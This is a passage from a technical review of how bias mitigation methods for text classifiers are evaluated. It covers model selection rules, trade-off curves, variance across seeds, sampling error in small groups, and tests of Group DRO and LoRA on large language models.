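Each method wins under at least one rule, so a researcher could make any of them look best. Some of the wins are probably due to chance, since the accuracy of the adversarial models chosen for lowest DTO varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, but the largest differences are not. Choosing for fairness alone gave an INLP model with a perfect fairness score and an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up about 30% of the biographies, so this model almost certainly labels everyone a professor. Its true positive rate would be 100% for professors and zero for every other occupation, whatever the person's gender or country.

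DTO penalises that model heavily, but it can still reward levelling down. The earlier example classifier, which scores 90 on one group and 70 on another of equal size, has an average of 80 and a gap of 20, so its DTO is 28.3. A classifier that scores 81 and 69 is worse for both groups but has a better (lower) DTO of 27.7.

The way of combining groups into one number can change the ranking too. Group scores of 60, 75 and 90 have a range of 30 points and an average distance from their mean of 10. Scores of 65, 65 and 90 have a smaller range, 25, but a larger average distance, 11.1. Han and colleagues show that many such choices are cases of a generalised mean of the values $v_1, \ldots, v_n$,

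$$\mathcal{M}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and a very negative $p$ approaches the lowest value. A public competition on toxic comments used $p = -5$ for group scores. For scores of 50, 80 and 90, that gives 60.6, between the minimum of 50 and the average of 73.3.

They also compare two models from a single training run without any mitigation, one saved after the fifth epoch and the other after the ninth. For paralegals, stopping earlier produced smaller gaps by both gender and economic status, but a substantially lower true positive rate for all four groups.

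### What the area under the curve leaves out

To avoid choosing a single model, Han and colleagues propose comparing whole trade-off curves. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train each method at many strengths, for example with different numbers of INLP projections, and plot every model by accuracy and fairness.
2. Keep the models that no other model of the same method beats on both measures. They form the method's curve.
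3. Compute the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off overall.

Diverse adversaries have the largest area (44.5), followed by the augmented adversary (44.0), adversarial removal (43.6) and INLP (39.8). The first three are within 0.9 of each other, and the results table doesn't show how much the areas vary between runs.

The area counts models that nobody would use, such as one that labels everyone a professor. A partial version counts only the part of the curve above some minimum accuracy or fairness. But neither version includes the worst-served group's score, and you can't work it out from a point on the curve. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and a 20-point gap between two groups, one of which supplies 10% of the data. The worst-served group's accuracy is 62% if it is the small group and 78% if it is the large one. Both cases are the same point on the plot, so they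 contribute the same area.

Plotting average accuracy against the worst group's score would solve this problem, and the method allows it. Han and colleagues also suggest publishing a table of true and predicted labels for each group. For the biographies with four groups, these tables would contain about 3,000 numbers, and readers could use them to compute the worst cell and nearly any gap.

### When every method gets its best settings

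If rankings depend on settings, methods that perform differently under one set-up may perform about equally well once each is tuned. Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, using seven algorithms that change the training objective. Their seven datasets are all tables of personal data, not text, with tasks such as predicting income, employment, loan risk or reoffending. The protected attribute is race in five datasets and age in two.

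Researchers trained small neural networks with seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size, three strengths of each bias mitigation algorithm, and several random seeds. An earlier benchmark that used a single combination had ranked HSIC first. HSIC penalises statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, which it estimates by comparing pairs of examples in a batch. On the income data, two other methods did as well or better under some of the new settings. HSIC was no longer the clear leader on the two smallest datasets either, probably because their small batches contain few pairs to compare.

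Ganesh and colleagues then kept only each algorithm's best trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity. They conclude that most algorithms can perform comparably when tuned, but their detailed results are more mixed. All seven algorithms were competitive on the German credit data, but they single out only three as excellent on the income data. They don't describe a separate validation set for picking the best trade-offs, so some of these may be due to a lucky run.

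The study supports scepticism about which algorithm is best, but it can't show whether any of them beats a well-tuned baseline because it didn't include ordinary training. It also doesn't report worst-group scores. For text, the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues are more informative. With equal tuning, the three methods that use group labels were within about two points of one another on the comments, which fits the claim. On the sentence pairs, however, Group DRO reached 78.0% in the worst cell, 8.4 points more than the next best method, so tuning doesn't make all methods equal on every task.

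When methods tie, training time and the stability of individual predictions can help in choosing between them. On one of the census datasets, HSIC took about ten minutes to train, while a simple penalty on the demographic parity gap took under seven, hardly longer than ordinary training. Ganesh and colleagues also measured how often a person's prediction changes between models of similar accuracy. On the income data, predictions changed for 17% of people with ordinary training and for 28–47% with the mitigation algorithms. Mitigation can therefore make an individual's result depend more on chance, even if the groups' results become more equal.

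### Different seeds, different gaps

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 language models to detect toxic text and repeated the training with different seeds. They used two datasets, Jigsaw, which contains comments on news articles, and HateXplain, which contains posts from Twitter and Gab. They compared texts that mention a religion with texts that don't, and did the same for race and gender. They measured fairness by the gap between the two groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever was larger.

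Fairness varied more than accuracy across seeds. For one large model on HateXplain, balanced accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%, while the gap for religion ranged from 11 to 30 points. On the larger Jigsaw dataset, the gap varied by up to 5 points. A researcher who ran a baseline and a mitigation method once each on HateXplain could therefore report a large improvement that came only from the seed.

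On Jigsaw, the gap generally kept shrinking as the training set grew, even after accuracy had stopped improving, but on HateXplain it went up and down without a clear trend. Larger models had slightly smaller gaps, but model size explained only 13% of the variation on Jigsaw (correlation −0.36) and 4% on HateXplain (−0.19).

Baldini and colleagues also tried adjusting the predictions after training. With BERT on Jigsaw, a method that transforms the predicted probabilities reduced the gap for religion from 18 to 8 points, for gender from 10 to 5, and for race from 10 to 9. The reduction for religion is larger than the variation between seeds, but the reduction for race is not. The gap for comments that mention Muslims fell from 20 to 11 points, while the gap for LGBT comments stayed at 15. Because these results are all gaps, we can't tell from them whether performance improved on the comments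 the model handled worse.

Running one trained model on more test data doesn't remove the variation between seeds. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, 2026) trained a speech recognition model with six seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The usual 95% interval, computed by resampling the test recordings of a single run, was only 1.76 points wide. In a separate test of accents, expanding the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the resampling interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates nine times narrower, but hardly changed the variation between seeds.

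If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two methods with $k$ runs each has to exceed roughly

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, $\sigma$ was about 2 points for ordinary fine-tuning on the comments. With one run per method, a difference would need to exceed 5.5 points, and with five runs about 2.5. Most of the gains over the baseline pass this test, but a difference of a point or two between mitigation methods does not.

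### Sampling error in a small group

A score on test data is an estimate of how the classifier would do on all texts of the same kind. If it gets a share $m$ of $n$ test cases right, the standard error given by Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

For a group with 100 test cases and 70% measured accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 0.046$, or 4.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 9 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases, and an interval of plus or minus one point would take about 8,000.

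Comparing two classifiers on the same test cases is more precise than testing them on separate ones, because many cases are easy or hard for both. Suppose a new method raises accuracy on the group's 100 test cases from 70% to 75%, correcting seven of the old one's errors and making two new ones. The standard error of the gain would be more than 6 points if each classifier had its own 100 cases. Using the same cases for both reduces it to about 3 points, but a 5-point gain is still inconclusive.

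The simple formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier gets ten out of ten cases right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which the software package *meval* (2025) uses for accuracy, gives a range of 72% to 100%. The package also lets users set a minimum group size, though this can exclude the groups that most need attention.

Some groups are too small for any interval to be useful. In the biographies that Han and colleagues used, about 1% of the 221 rappers in the training data are women from less wealthy countries. The test set probably contains about one such person, so the true positive rate for this group would be either 0% or 100%. That rate still counts as much as any other group's in the gap for rappers.

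### Why the lowest score looks too low

Taking the minimum over groups picks out whichever group had both poor performance and bad luck in the test sample. If $\hat{M}_g$ is the measured score for group $g$ and $M_g$ its true score, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat{M}_g\right] \le \min_g M_g$$

Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate for every group, and each group has 100 separate test cases. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is 4 points. With two groups, the lower score will be about 78% on average. With 16 groups, the lowest will average about 73% and the highest about 87%, an apparent 14-point gap. With 72 groups, the lowest will average about 70%. The effect is weaker when groups overlap, because they share test cases, but adding groups still tends to lower the measured worst-group accuracy.

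Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, demonstrated the same problem for gaps. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six gap measures they tested were too high on average. For the variance between $K$ groups, one can subtract the part due to sampling:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{Var}(\hat{M}_1, \ldots, \hat{M}_K) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} \text{SE}_g^2$$

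If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and each has a standard error of 4, the corrected variance is $25 - 16 = 9$, so the true standard deviation is about 3 points. On the income data, the uncorrected figures indicated clear differences in the true positive rate by race and by age, but after a version of this correction, the intervals included zero.

Comparing models by their lowest measured cell score can understate the gain from mitigation, because sampling error can bias that minimum more for the mitigated model than for the baseline. If a baseline scores 57% in one cell and over 75% in all others, the same cell will be lowest in nearly every sample, so the measured minimum is about right on average. If mitigation brings all the cells to about 72%, any of them could come out lowest by chance, and the measured minimum will be too low on average.

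Himmelreich and colleagues propose reporting an accuracy level that every group can be shown to reach. They subtract 1.64 standard errors from each group's measured accuracy and report the lowest result. At 70% measured accuracy, a group with 100 cases would count as 62.5% and one with 1,000 cases as 67.6%. This gives developers a reason to collect more data on small groups, though with many groups the subtracted margin needs to be larger to account for the number of tests.

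### A fair comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Sampling error also affects the choice of model. Suppose 50 settings all have a true accuracy of 70% in the worst group, which has 100 validation cases. If their measured scores vary independently, the best score will be about 80%, but the setting that achieved it will still average 70% on new test data. A method tried with 50 settings therefore has an unfair advantage over a baseline tried with one if both report their best validation score. To avoid this bias, researchers need a test set that played no part in the tuning.

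When few validation examples have group labels, choosing a model by its worst-group performance can lead to a worse choice. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies algorithms for learning with many groups, recommends tuning on overall loss in that case, because the worst group's loss is too noisy. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) instead suggests averaging the scores of several of the lowest-scoring groups. In its image experiments with many groups, models chosen this way had better worst-group accuracy on the test data.

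In a fair test, ordinary fine-tuning has the same pretrained model, tuning budget, number of seeds, selection rule and access to group labels as the method it is compared with. If that method also trains on the labelled validation examples, as deep feature reweighting does, the baseline should be able to train on them too. Otherwise, part of the gain may come from the extra data.

It helps to report the baseline twice, once with the model selected on average accuracy and once on worst-group accuracy. The difference in worst-group accuracy between the two shows how much group labels help with model selection, and only the new method's gain over the second baseline is due to its training. The court-case experiments seem to have selected both the baseline and the mitigation models on overall macro-F1. Selecting on worst-group performance might have raised all their scores, but with such small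 groups the selection would have been very noisy.

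## Do the findings hold for larger models and adapter training?

It isn't known whether the findings hold for larger models and adapter training. Most tests so far used BERT or a model of similar size, with about 110 million parameters. Many developers now adapt models with billions of parameters by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Several experiments come close, but no study seems to have compared the standard mitigation algorithms with equally well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning on a text classifier built this way and reported the score for the worst-served demographic group.

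New studies still often use small models. *Not Safe for All* (2026), which examines how safety filters for image generators treat different English dialects, tests Group DRO on DistilBERT. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) applies Group DRO and related methods to the CivilComments data, but its classifier takes only n-grams (short sequences of words or characters) as input.

### How LoRA works

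Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of memory. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, point out that the gradients of a model with 70 billion parameters alone fill 130 gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the pretrained weights. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and adds their product:

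$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\; r \ll \min(d, k)$$

The number $r$ is the rank. A typical matrix in Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many. Developers usually add a pair of these matrices to some of the matrices in every layer and put a new classification layer on top. Unlike training on a frozen encoder, LoRA therefore changes how the model represents a text.

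LoRA determines which weights training can change, and most mitigation algorithms change what training tries to achieve, so a developer can combine them. Leaving out the classification layer, Group DRO with LoRA would be

$$\min_{A,B}\; \max_g\; R_g(W + BA)$$

LoRA may affect groups differently even without mitigation. Ding and colleagues note that two other techniques that limit what a model can fit, deleting weights and training with privacy noise, can hurt small groups most. But reweighting loses its effect when a model fits every training example, so a limit on fitting could help Group DRO. This benefit may be small, because LoRA could match full fine-tuning on both training and test data in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

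### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to recognise hate speech. They used four datasets of tweet-sized texts, grouped respectively by the gender, race, religion and sexuality of the people the texts target. Each dataset has between 6,081 and 13,976 texts. The researchers trained with five random seeds and held out a fifth of the texts each time.

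LoRA and full fine-tuning showed no consistent difference in fairness. Accuracy on the worst subgroup was about the same with both techniques, and so was the gap between the best and worst subgroups. In the religion data, which technique looked fairer could depend on whether the model was Llama or Mistral. LoRA's rank also made little difference. Models trained with LoRA showed signs of overconfidence, with more of their probabilities close to 0 or 1, which matters to a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators.

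An additional experiment suggests that how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning depends on the quality of the pretrained model. When a smaller image model estimated people's ages from photographs, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning on faces of Black people. With a stronger image model, the difference disappeared.

Both LoRA and full fine-tuning minimise the average loss in this comparison, and neither is a mitigation algorithm. The result is reassuring for a developer who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA to save money, but it doesn't show whether Group DRO or balancing would help with either method. It also doesn't show that models with 7 billion parameters treat groups more equally than BERT does, because the experiment didn't include BERT. The experiment could also have missed small differences. A test set for religion has about 1,216 texts, so a subgroup that makes up a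 tenth of it has about 120. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for that subgroup is almost 4 points in a single run.

### Combining models trained on separate groups

Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, come closer to testing mitigation on a large classifier. They used Llama-2 7B and 6,898 texts from the same hate-speech collection. Their results for LoRA and full fine-tuning agree with those of Ding and colleagues. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the texts about each subgroup, subtracted the original weights $\theta_0$ from each copy's weights $\theta_g$, and added all the differences back to the original model:

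$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_g (\theta_g - \theta_0)$$

They show that this acts, to a first approximation, like reweighting the groups. Because every group has the same coefficient $\lambda$, it resembles balancing them, although the training never mixes their texts.

Compared with full fine-tuning, the combined model had similar accuracy and was fairer for five of the seven gender subgroups but only three of the eight race subgroups. The fairness measures are gaps between groups, not worst-group performance. One is based on demographic parity, which penalises even a perfect classifier if some subgroups attract more hate speech than others. The accompanying theory assumes that all subgroups attract hate speech at the same rate.

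Adding the difference for one group sometimes hurt another. When the researchers added the difference for texts about women to a fully fine-tuned model, accuracy rose on texts about trans women, but the fairness measures for men tended to get worse. Adding the difference for texts about Native Americans left accuracy stable but widened the gaps.

Some subgroups are too small to support firm conclusions. The data contain 114 texts about non-binary people and 59 in the "other" gender category. If the researchers held out a fifth for testing, as Ding and colleagues did, the test set had about 23 and 12 of these texts, and one changed prediction would move a group's accuracy by about 4 or 8 points, respectively.

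### Does a larger model help the worst group by itself?

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ordinary training on image models and BERT models of different sizes until they fitted nearly all the training data. Larger pretrained models never did worse on the worst group. They did better on the Waterbirds images and on the sentence pairs where words such as "never" are a misleading shortcut, but size made no clear difference on photographs of celebrities. Models that started from random weights didn't improve with size, so the benefit seems to depend on pretraining.

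The BERT models had only 2 to 12 layers, and the largest was the 110-million-parameter version used in most mitigation studies. The groups in the sentence pairs aren't demographic, but for texts that mention a religion, race or gender, Baldini and colleagues found that model size explained little of the variation in gaps.

Pham and colleagues found that Group DRO was generally still better than ordinary training and recommend it when group labels are available. But they describe an earlier study, led by Shiori Sagawa, in which larger models did worse on the worst group when training gave extra weight to minority groups. If both patterns hold for models with billions of parameters, ordinary fine-tuning would improve with size while simple reweighting would lose some of its advantage. Early stopping might prevent that loss, as it did for Group DRO with BERT.

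### Group DRO on models with up to 70 billion parameters

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of group-robust training on large language models. It fine-tunes four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. The models read sentences from messages between patients and clinicians. For each sentence, they assign one or more of nine codes, such as shared decision-making, choose a more specific sub-code, and copy out the words that support the choice.

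The three smaller models scored lower with standard Group DRO than with ordinary fine-tuning, by an average of 1.9 F1 points on the codes and 1.6 on the sub-codes. Fodeh and colleagues attribute this to how the method sets its weights. Each batch contains few or no examples of each group, so the measured losses are noisy. Because the weights must add up to one, raising a hard group's weight also lowers the others' weights.

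Their own method, STaR-DRO, keeps a running average of each group's loss:

$$L_g \leftarrow (1-\rho)\, L_g + \rho\, \hat{L}_g$$

Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the loss in the current batch and $\rho$ sets how quickly the average changes. A group missing from the batch keeps its old average. The method raises the weight of groups that stay hard, up to a limit, and leaves the rest at their normal weight. It improved F1 on both codes and sub-codes for all four models. The average gain was 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 over standard Group DRO.

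The average loss per group on validation data was 21.3% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and 14.8% lower than with standard Group DRO. These figures imply that Group DRO also lowered the group losses, by roughly 8%, even though its F1 was lower. A model can become less confident in its wrong answers without getting more answers right, so lower group losses are weak evidence that the worst group benefits.

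This experiment shows that Group DRO can need changes to work well on large models with small training sets (here 1,268 sentences). Its groups are the nine codes, which classify message content rather than people, so it can't show whether older patients or women would get better predictions.

### Group DRO in speech recognition

Swain, van Zee and Søgaard (2024) tested a larger model with demographic groups, but on speech recognition rather than text classification. In *On Mitigating Performance Disparities in Multilingual Speech Recognition*, they adapted the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper, with 1.55 billion parameters, to speeches in the European Parliament. They trained a separate model for each of 16 languages, using adapters, which are small added layers, instead of changing all of Whisper's weights. Spectral decoupling is another method meant to stop a model from relying on a few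 dominant features. Adapter fusion uses an extra layer to combine three adapters, one trained ordinarily, one with Group DRO and one with spectral decoupling. The table gives average word error rates, so lower is better.

| Method | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of adapters | 9.9 | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| LoRA | 12.4 | 13.3 | 0.9 |
| Group DRO | 10.3 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 10.4 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
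| Adapter fusion | 9.4 | 10.0 | 0.6 |

Group DRO cut the gap in error rates between men and women by two thirds, but only because the model got worse for women. The error rate for men, the worse-served group, stayed the same. Adapter fusion lowered the error rate for both groups and left the gap unchanged. Swain and colleagues observe that someone who follows Rawls should prefer fusion, while an egalitarian would prefer something like Group DRO. Fusion also has more trainable weights than a single adapter. Combining three ordinary adapters would show how much of its gain comes from the extra weights rather than the fairness methods.

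LoRA had the widest gap, which seems to conflict with the hate-speech results. But LoRA was also clearly less accurate for every group here, whereas in the hate-speech experiments it performed about as well as full fine-tuning. The wider gap may be a side effect of this lower accuracy.

Adding a fairness penalty to LoRA training can also cause levelling down by design. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) penalises the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served patient groups. Like the equal-opportunity penalties for text, this penalty pushes the model away from the correct answer for the best-served group.

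### Generative models that classify from instructions

Large models can also classify texts without any fine-tuning. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* compares several ways of debiasing two Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, when they classify people's occupations in a reduced version of Bias in Bios. Prefix prompting adds an instruction to be fair. In self-debiasing, the model first explains which answers rely on invalid assumptions. DDP, another prompting method, uses a causal analysis of how stereotypes enter the training data.

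The paper's own two methods edit the model by holding certain neurons at a constant value. The forward method selects neurons in the last layer that make the model confident about a person's group after it reads a stereotyped word. The backward method selects neurons that make the model's output differ when only the group in the text changes. The gap in the table is the root mean square over occupations.

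| Method | 8B: men | 8B: women | 8B: gap | 3B: men | 3B: women | 3B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 76.4% | 28.5 | 68.7% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Prefix prompting | 69.8% | 78.4% | 28.9 | 67.4% | 74.1% | 30.9 |
| Self-debiasing | 73.9% | 79.5% | 25.9 | 67.9% | 74.0% | 30.2 |
| DDP | 74.3% | 80.5% | 30.4 | 53.9% | 56.1% | 29.1 |
| Forward edit | 69.9% | 77.5% | 26.4 | 76.2% | 78.5% | 14.9 |
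| Backward edit | 71.6% | 70.6% | 6.5 | 70.0% | 79.4% | 10.5 |

On the larger model, the backward edit cut the accuracy gap between men and women by about three quarters. But it raised the lower of the two accuracies by only 1.4 points, because accuracy for women fell by almost 6 points, to below that for men. DDP raised the lower accuracy by 5.1 points, though the gap grew slightly. On the smaller model, DDP lowered accuracy by 15 points for men and 19 for women. A method that works on one model may therefore fail on another, even within the same family.

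With the backward edit on the smaller model, the difference in accuracy between women and men grew from 6 to 9 points, even though the gap over occupations fell by more than half. The two measures can change in opposite directions because accuracy gives common occupations more weight, while the gap counts all occupations equally. Women and men also hold different jobs, so accuracy can differ between them even if the model treats them identically within each occupation.

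Without debiasing, both models were less accurate than the BERT classifiers described earlier (about 80–82%) and had larger gaps (BERT's were 15 to 20 points). The comparison is rough because the test data differ, but it gives no reason to think that a larger model solves the problem when it only follows instructions.

The choice of model can matter more than most debiasing. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, had 16 open models with up to 9 billion parameters classify 30,000 biographies, and used results from 56 models on 2,000 toxic and harmless comments. They developed a method that sends each new text to one model and gradually learns which model $a$ has the highest value of

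$$U_a = \text{accuracy}_a - \lambda\,\text{gap}_a - \text{cost}_a$$

The results for a policy that takes turns among the models show how much the models differ. The average model was 17.8 points less accurate than the best one on biographies and 16.7 points less accurate on comments. The average model's gap was 10.4 points larger than the smallest gap on biographies and 12.9 points larger on comments.

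The gap here is based on demographic parity. A model that gave everyone the same label would satisfy demographic parity, so the model with the smallest gap may well perform poorly for both women and men. Kher and colleagues didn't fine-tune or debias any of the language models.

### Stereotype scores and the effect of fine-tuning

Much of the research on debiasing large models measures stereotypes instead of performance on groups, and a method can improve one without improving the other. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, the 8-billion-parameter model preferred the stereotyped completion in 77% of StereoSet's gender examples. DDP left this unchanged, and the forward edit reduced it to 69%. On biographies, however, DDP raised accuracy for men by 5 points, while the forward edit raised it by less than one. On the smaller model, DDP reduced the preference for stereotypes from 82% to 77% but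 ruined the occupation classifier.

Fine-tuning alone can also change a stereotype score. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, removed stereotypes from a collection of texts and balanced how often it mentioned different groups. They then fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the edited texts, but the models did not consistently improve on bias benchmarks. Görge and colleagues criticise other studies for often ignoring the effect of fine-tuning itself.

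Comparing a debiased model with one that was not fine-tuned can overstate the effect of debiasing, because ordinary fine-tuning might produce much of the same improvement. Suppose that a pretrained model prefers stereotypes 65% of the time, and that this falls to 57% after fine-tuning on debiased text and 58% after fine-tuning on the original text. Debiasing the text then accounts for only one of the 8 percentage points. Similarly, a Llama fine-tuned with Group DRO might have a much higher worst-group score than a Llama that only follows instructions, but so might a Llama with ordinary fine-tuning.

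### What a direct test would involve

CivilComments-WILDS would be a good dataset for the missing comparison because BERT's results on it are well established. Researchers could adapt a model of several billion parameters with LoRA, using ordinary fine-tuning, class balancing, cell balancing and Group DRO. Each method would need the same tuning budget and selection rule. Scores for all 16 cells would show which groups gained, and running BERT with the same budget would separate the effect of model size from the effect of mitigation.

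Class balancing would probably still help, because toxic comments are rare in these data and minimising the average loss favours the common label whatever the model's size. Gains from discouraging shortcuts are harder to predict. They could shrink if larger models rely less on shortcuts, or fit the rare examples so easily that giving those examples extra weight has no effect.
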